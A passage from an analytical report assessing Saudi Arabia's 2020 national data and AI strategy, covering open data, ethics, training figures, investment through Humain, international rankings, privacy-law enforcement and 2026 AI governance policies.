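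SDAIA was most specific about open data. First it would issue a policy for the whole government and ensure agencies collected data in readable formats. Selected ministries would then publish their most timely and complete datasets, to see whether outside organisations used them. From 2025 all agencies would publish "by default", by which SDAIA meant releasing everything that does not compromise security, data protection or privacy. How much data the public would get therefore depended on how agencies interpreted those exceptions. The Interim Regulations already made secrecy the default for political and security data.

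### Ethics and risk

On regulation, SDAIA mainly promises to enact "the most welcoming legislation for Data & AI businesses and talents". The English version also lists "minimum red-tape" among the attractions of the Saudi market, a phrase with no equivalent in the Arabic. SDAIA also commits all initiatives to meeting "the best sustainability and ethical standards available", and a framework for ethical development would guide the country's standards on data protection and privacy. SDAIA argues that this framework would benefit society and give investors the stability they need.

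Laws that welcome companies can coexist with ethical standards, since companies often prefer clear rules to uncertain ones. The two conflict when a safeguard costs money or delays a product, and SDAIA does not say which would then come first. Nor does it say who would judge whether an initiative met the best available standards, or what would happen if it did not. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a comparison of the six Gulf strategies, describes the region's approach as "soft regulation", which relies more on ethical principles than on binding rules. It also warns of "ethicswashing", where talk of ethics replaces real constraints. The 2020 Saudi text fits the description of soft regulation, although SDAIA promised further regulation.

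The strategy names, in a single parenthesis, three challenges that AI creates: data protection, automation and cybersecurity. SDAIA returns to data protection in its plans for regulation. It treats automation only as a skills problem, aiming to help Saudis cope with the disruption, and offers nothing for people who lose their jobs and cannot retrain. It has no initiative for cybersecurity, perhaps because the National Cybersecurity Authority was already responsible for it.

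The strategy has no measures to address harm from AI systems themselves. SDAIA wanted AI in healthcare and transport, where a faulty system can injure people, but did not call for testing before use, a duty to report accidents or rules on who is liable. It did not discuss deliberate misuse, such as fraud or unlawful surveillance, or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. SDAIA also presented new cities as test beds that offered a chance "to explore untested areas in Data & AI", but did not say how their residents would be protected.

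At least one other Arab government had already raised these dangers, although AI systems were much weaker in 2020 and a government could reasonably have thought some of the dangers remote. The Arab Reform Initiative found that Egypt's 2019 strategy mentioned fears that AI might spiral out of control, reinforce gender inequality, and endanger culture and language. The summit speeches were more cautious than the Saudi strategy but no more specific. Arab News' *Saudi crown prince calls for global collaboration to unlock benefits of AI* (2020) reports that the crown prince, in a speech Alghamdi read on his behalf, called for "reliable and responsible uses" of AI.

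### The missing detail

Albright Stonebridge Group wrote on 27 October 2020, six days after the launch, that the strategy contained "limited concrete detail about the implementation". SDAIA gave no budget for any of the fifteen streams and seldom named a stream's lead agency. The consultancy also could not tell how SDAIA would divide the work of attracting investors with the Ministry of Investment, which was already trying to bring in foreign AI companies.

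There is a reasonable case for a short public text. SDAIA planned to spend 2021 testing its initiatives, and the plans for the five sectors were still to come, so a detailed programme published in 2020 might soon have been out of date. Foreign companies and investors, who were clearly among the intended readers, needed to know the general direction and whom to contact. A government may also have good reason not to reveal how much it is willing to pay in incentives before negotiating with the companies that will receive them.

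None of this explains the missing definitions. In a few lines, SDAIA could have named the open data index, given the current number of specialists and said what counts as a start-up, without revealing anything sensitive. Because it did not, it could choose the measure for most of its targets later, when it knew which one would show the best result.

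## How far had the 2030 targets been met by late 2026?

By late 2026, progress varied widely between targets. By its own count, SDAIA had trained nearly three-quarters of the specialists and experts it wanted. Saudi Arabia placed in the top 15 in one of two AI rankings, and it came first in one open data index and 41st in another. On the investment target, SDAIA's spokesman referred questions about company spending to the companies.

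### Skills

SDAIA says 1,563,983 citizens have benefited from its training programmes, including 14,495 specialists and experts. These are the latest figures, from Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI*, a 2026 report from the state news agency.

The count of 14,495 is a better measure of Alghamdi's promise to train 20,000 people than of the written target, which is for people in the workforce. It presumably leaves out specialists who trained at a university or came from abroad, and it may include some people who do not work with data, so the number of specialists in the workforce could be higher or lower.

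The literacy target, 40% of the workforce, is harder to judge. If every beneficiary had a job, 1.56 million people would be 40% of a workforce of 3.9 million. Roughly that many Saudi citizens are in the labour force, but the total including foreign workers is several times larger. SDAIA is therefore close to the target or far from it depending on whether foreigners count, which it did not specify in 2020. The beneficiaries may also include students and retired people, and someone who took two courses may be counted twice.

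Most of them seem to have come through "One Million Saudis in AI", known as SAMAI. When the Cabinet named 2026 the Year of AI, Alghamdi said that SAMAI had trained more than a million citizens in one year, according to Okaz. But in September 2026 SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed al-Shahrani, told the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that the authority aimed to train a million Saudis and had reached just over 120,000, about 58% of them women. The two figures cannot both be totals for the same programme. Al-Shahrani may have meant a newer phase, since SDAIA has started a second round of SAMAI with 11 ministries to teach government employees to use AI. Unless the difference is explained, the figure of a million is weak evidence of how many people have basic AI skills.

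Outside assessments of Saudi talent are less favourable. EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world* reports that the country came 60th for talent in the 2024 Global AI Index, compiled by the British news company Tortoise Media. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy, makes major progress* (2024) reports that Tortoise advised the government to consider investing in talent. In November 2026, the news site Akhbaar24 reported an SDAIA study that ranked the kingdom third in the world for growth in AI talent. Both rankings could be right, because a country with few specialists can increase their number quickly and still have few.

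### Investment and Humain

SDAIA wanted SAR 30 billion of foreign investment and SAR 45 billion of local investment by 2030. Al-Shahrani did not give a total for either. He told Al-Eqtisadiah that government spending on AI rose by about 56% between 2023 and 2024, but without a starting amount, that increase can't be compared with the targets.

The communications ministry (MCIT) has published the closest figure to a total for investment. Its *Saudi Arabia Strengthens Its Global Position in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than 60 data centres with investments of over SAR 16 billion ($4.3 billion), about a fifth of the combined target. Their capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to more than 440 in 2025. The count includes data centres of every kind, many of which probably do ordinary storage and cloud work. The investment figure does not separate foreign from Saudi money, and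 it leaves out software and research.

Much of the newer state money goes to Humain, an AI company that the crown prince launched in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. PIF also gave it the job of streamlining existing data centre projects and buying hardware (Public Investment Fund, 2025). Later that year Humain took over the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, an earlier state venture, according to Wamda (2025).

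In October 2025, PIF and the state oil company Aramco announced that Aramco would take a minority stake in Humain. They completed the deal a year later, according to Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. PIF kept 51%. Aramco is to contribute about SAR 9.9 billion in cash during 2026, as well as computing and other digital assets.

This transaction has been completed, not just announced, but it provides little evidence of outside confidence in Saudi AI. The state controls both shareholders, so the cash could count only towards the local half of the target. Humain also still has to spend it. If officials later added Aramco's payment to the cost of the data centres it funded, they would count the same money twice.

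Other sums are further from being spent:

- Humain and Infra, the state infrastructure fund, signed financing deals worth $667 million in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
- Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, nearly seven times what the whole country had in 2025.
- The company is preparing for a possible stock market listing but has not announced a definite date or size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

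Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and xAI. The partnerships may bring expertise, but they are not necessarily foreign investment, since money leaves the kingdom when Humain buys American chips.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* placed Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment, according to MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). This is the best sign of private interest and an impressive result for an economy of its size, but the ranking does not show how much of the SAR 75 billion has arrived.

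### Start-ups, research and open data

*Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July by the advisory firm DGA Group, still listed 300 start-ups among the strategy's goals but gave no current number. Saudi Arabia ranked seventh for its "commercial ecosystem" in the 2024 Global AI Index, but that score covers AI business in general, and a few very large state-backed companies could raise it without any increase in start-ups.

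The index does not show whether Saudi Arabia has met its target of a top-20 place for publications either. EnterpriseAM reported that the country came tenth for AI "output", but evidently meant the overall scale of AI activity rather than research papers, since it contrasted this with 24th place for output relative to population and economy.

Whether Saudi Arabia has met SDAIA's target of a top-10 ranking for open data depends on the index used. The country came first in the Open Government Data Index, part of the United Nations' 2024 survey of digital government. That index mainly assesses a government's open data policies, its portal and its efforts to get people to use the data. Saudi Arabia came 41st of 197 countries in the 2024 Open Data Inventory, which measures how complete and accessible a country's official statistics are. The results are compatible because a government can have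 good policies and a good portal while its published statistics still have gaps.

Agencies have published more data. The national portal held about 11,400 datasets from 289 organisations in June 2025, up from some 8,700 the year before. These counts do not measure how current or useful the datasets are. *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in Online Services Index* (Hassan, 2026) reported a newer result in November, but that ranking concerns online services rather than published datasets.

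The Data Monetization Policy that SDAIA issued in June 2026 may also work against open data. It lets agencies earn revenue from products based on government data, though not from raw data. According to DGA Group, existing rules on freedom of information still apply, but an agency that can sell an analysis of its records has a reason not to publish them in a form that lets anyone produce the same analysis for free.

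### The "top 15" goal

Whether Saudi Arabia has met Alghamdi's best-known goal, a top-15 ranking, also depends on the index used. The country rose from 31st to 14th in the Global AI Index in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*. By that measure, it met the goal six years early. In Oxford Insights' index of government AI readiness, it ranked 23rd the same year, up from 38th in 2020 but still outside the top 15.

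Tortoise scored 83 countries on 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th in Global AI Index, 1st in Arab world* (2024). Oxford Insights used 40 indicators and focused on whether governments are ready to use AI. Saudi Arabia's best result in the Tortoise index was first place for government strategy, a category that rewards official plans and public money. The overall rank is therefore a partly circular test of the strategy, because announcing and funding a plan improves a country's rank before the plan has achieved anything.

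A more recent ranking of 70 countries by the Swiss business school IMD placed the kingdom fourth both for carrying out its national AI strategy and for companies' adoption of AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). These are component rankings, not the kingdom's overall place. IMD relies partly on surveys of executives, so the results may reflect managers' views of the strategy more than what the government has done.

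### Binding laws and voluntary rules

The target of "high maturity" in legislation has no scale, but the data rules are clearly stronger than in 2020. The Interim Regulations contained no fines. On 16 September 2021, King Salman issued the Personal Data Protection Law, which SDAIA had drafted. According to Baker McKenzie, the law made SDAIA the regulator for the first two years, after which the NDMO could take over. The NDMO is part of SDAIA, so a transfer would have changed little.

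Full enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law began on 14 September 2024, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). By mid-January 2026, SDAIA had announced 48 decisions against violators, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the first substantive wave. The committees that decide these cases can issue warnings and fine an organisation up to SAR 5 million, or twice that for a repeat violation. An accused company has five days to respond and can appeal to a court within 60 days of learning of the decision.

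The offences in Okaz's report on the committees are fairly ordinary: marketing to people without their explicit consent, failing to report a data breach within 72 hours, and not appointing a data protection officer. The newspaper does not name the offenders, so it is unclear whether any was a government body. Clyde & Co describes the committees as independent, but SDAIA writes their rules of procedure. SDAIA also runs much of the government's data infrastructure, which makes the right of appeal even more important.

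The rules written specifically for AI are mostly voluntary. SDAIA issued ethical principles in 2022 and a National AI Risk Management Framework in 2026. DGA Group dates the framework's release to 14 July, while Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported it in late September. The framework gives agencies and companies a common method for identifying what could go wrong with an AI system, scoring each risk by probability and impact, deciding how to treat it, and monitoring it throughout the system's life. It is not binding, but it begins to fill the gap that the 2020 strategy left on harm from AI systems.

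Between April and June 2026, SDAIA consulted the public on a stronger measure, a Responsible AI Policy covering government, business and non-profit organisations. It would sort AI systems by risk, require developers to register some of them, and introduce audits and ethics labels. If SDAIA adopts the policy with real penalties, it would do more for the maturity of AI legislation than the principles and the framework together.

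*AI Governance in the GCC States*, the most detailed independent study of these rules, supports a cautious view. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens analysed the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies, along with related laws and policies up to January 2025. They coded the texts by theme, with an agreement score between coders of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their finding of "soft regulation" is based partly on developments in 2024, when the region gained four new governance documents but only one new legal provision on AI.

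They compared the ethical principles in the Gulf strategies and found privacy, accountability, transparency and fairness in the Saudi one, but not human oversight or "robustness and safety", each of which appears in three of the others. They judged that Saudi Arabia had a clear vision and strong backing from its leaders, but that it should involve more start-ups, researchers and civil society groups and strengthen its accountability rules.

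The study has limits, which its three authors acknowledge. It relies on documents, which show what governments intend but can miss what officials do in practice. It also came too early to cover the 48 privacy decisions or the 2026 framework. It describes the $20 billion investment target as money that Saudi Arabia had "committed".

### The strategy in the Year of AI

The government had apparently not replaced the 2020 strategy by mid-2026. DGA Group wrote in July that the strategy still guided SDAIA's work, and listed the same headline goals as in 2020. SDAIA had set its targets two years before ChatGPT was released, when few people expected a government to need its own Arabic chatbot or gigawatts of computing power.

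The Year of AI, which the government declared on 10 March 2026, brought more new policies than new targets. Besides the risk framework and the Responsible AI Policy, SDAIA drafted an AI-First Policy that would make agencies consider AI by default for their services and operations. The National Cybersecurity Authority drafted voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems. Some ministries started their own projects, and the Ministry of Commerce adopted a computing cluster from Humain.

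DGA Group attributes the new urgency to the limits of the government's expensive construction projects, added budget pressure from a recent regional conflict, and the better long-term returns that the digital economy seemed to offer. The trouble with construction projects also matters for the strategy itself, because SDAIA had planned to use new cities as test beds for AI research.

### How much of the change came from the strategy

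The strategy probably had the most influence on SDAIA's own work. The 2020 plan included training, data publication and ethical rules, and SDAIA carried them out. The strategy's influence on the privacy law is less certain, since the NDMO had written interim rules on personal data before the strategy came out and might well have turned them into a law anyway.

The strategy deserves much less credit for the investment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments and investors in many countries rushed to spend on AI, and Saudi Arabia had a large sovereign wealth fund to draw on. Inc. Arabia's *Saudi Arabia Leads MENA in AI Government Strategy* reports that Tortoise attributed the kingdom's rise in its index to heavy government investment, including a $40 billion commitment. That commitment alone is twice the strategy's investment target. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates, which had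 a different strategy, also rose in the same edition, from 28th to 20th.

SDAIA had planned a risk-sharing fund for investors. The government instead built a company, Humain, gave it to PIF and brought in Aramco as the second shareholder. The state can build data centres faster through its own company than by subsidising others to build them, but it then bears most of the risk.

The strategy plausibly made later progress easier. Data centre capacity was already growing before Humain existed, and trained staff and clearer data rules make a country more attractive to technology companies. But even a rough estimate of the strategy's effect would need the starting figures for 2020, which SDAIA left out of the strategy.
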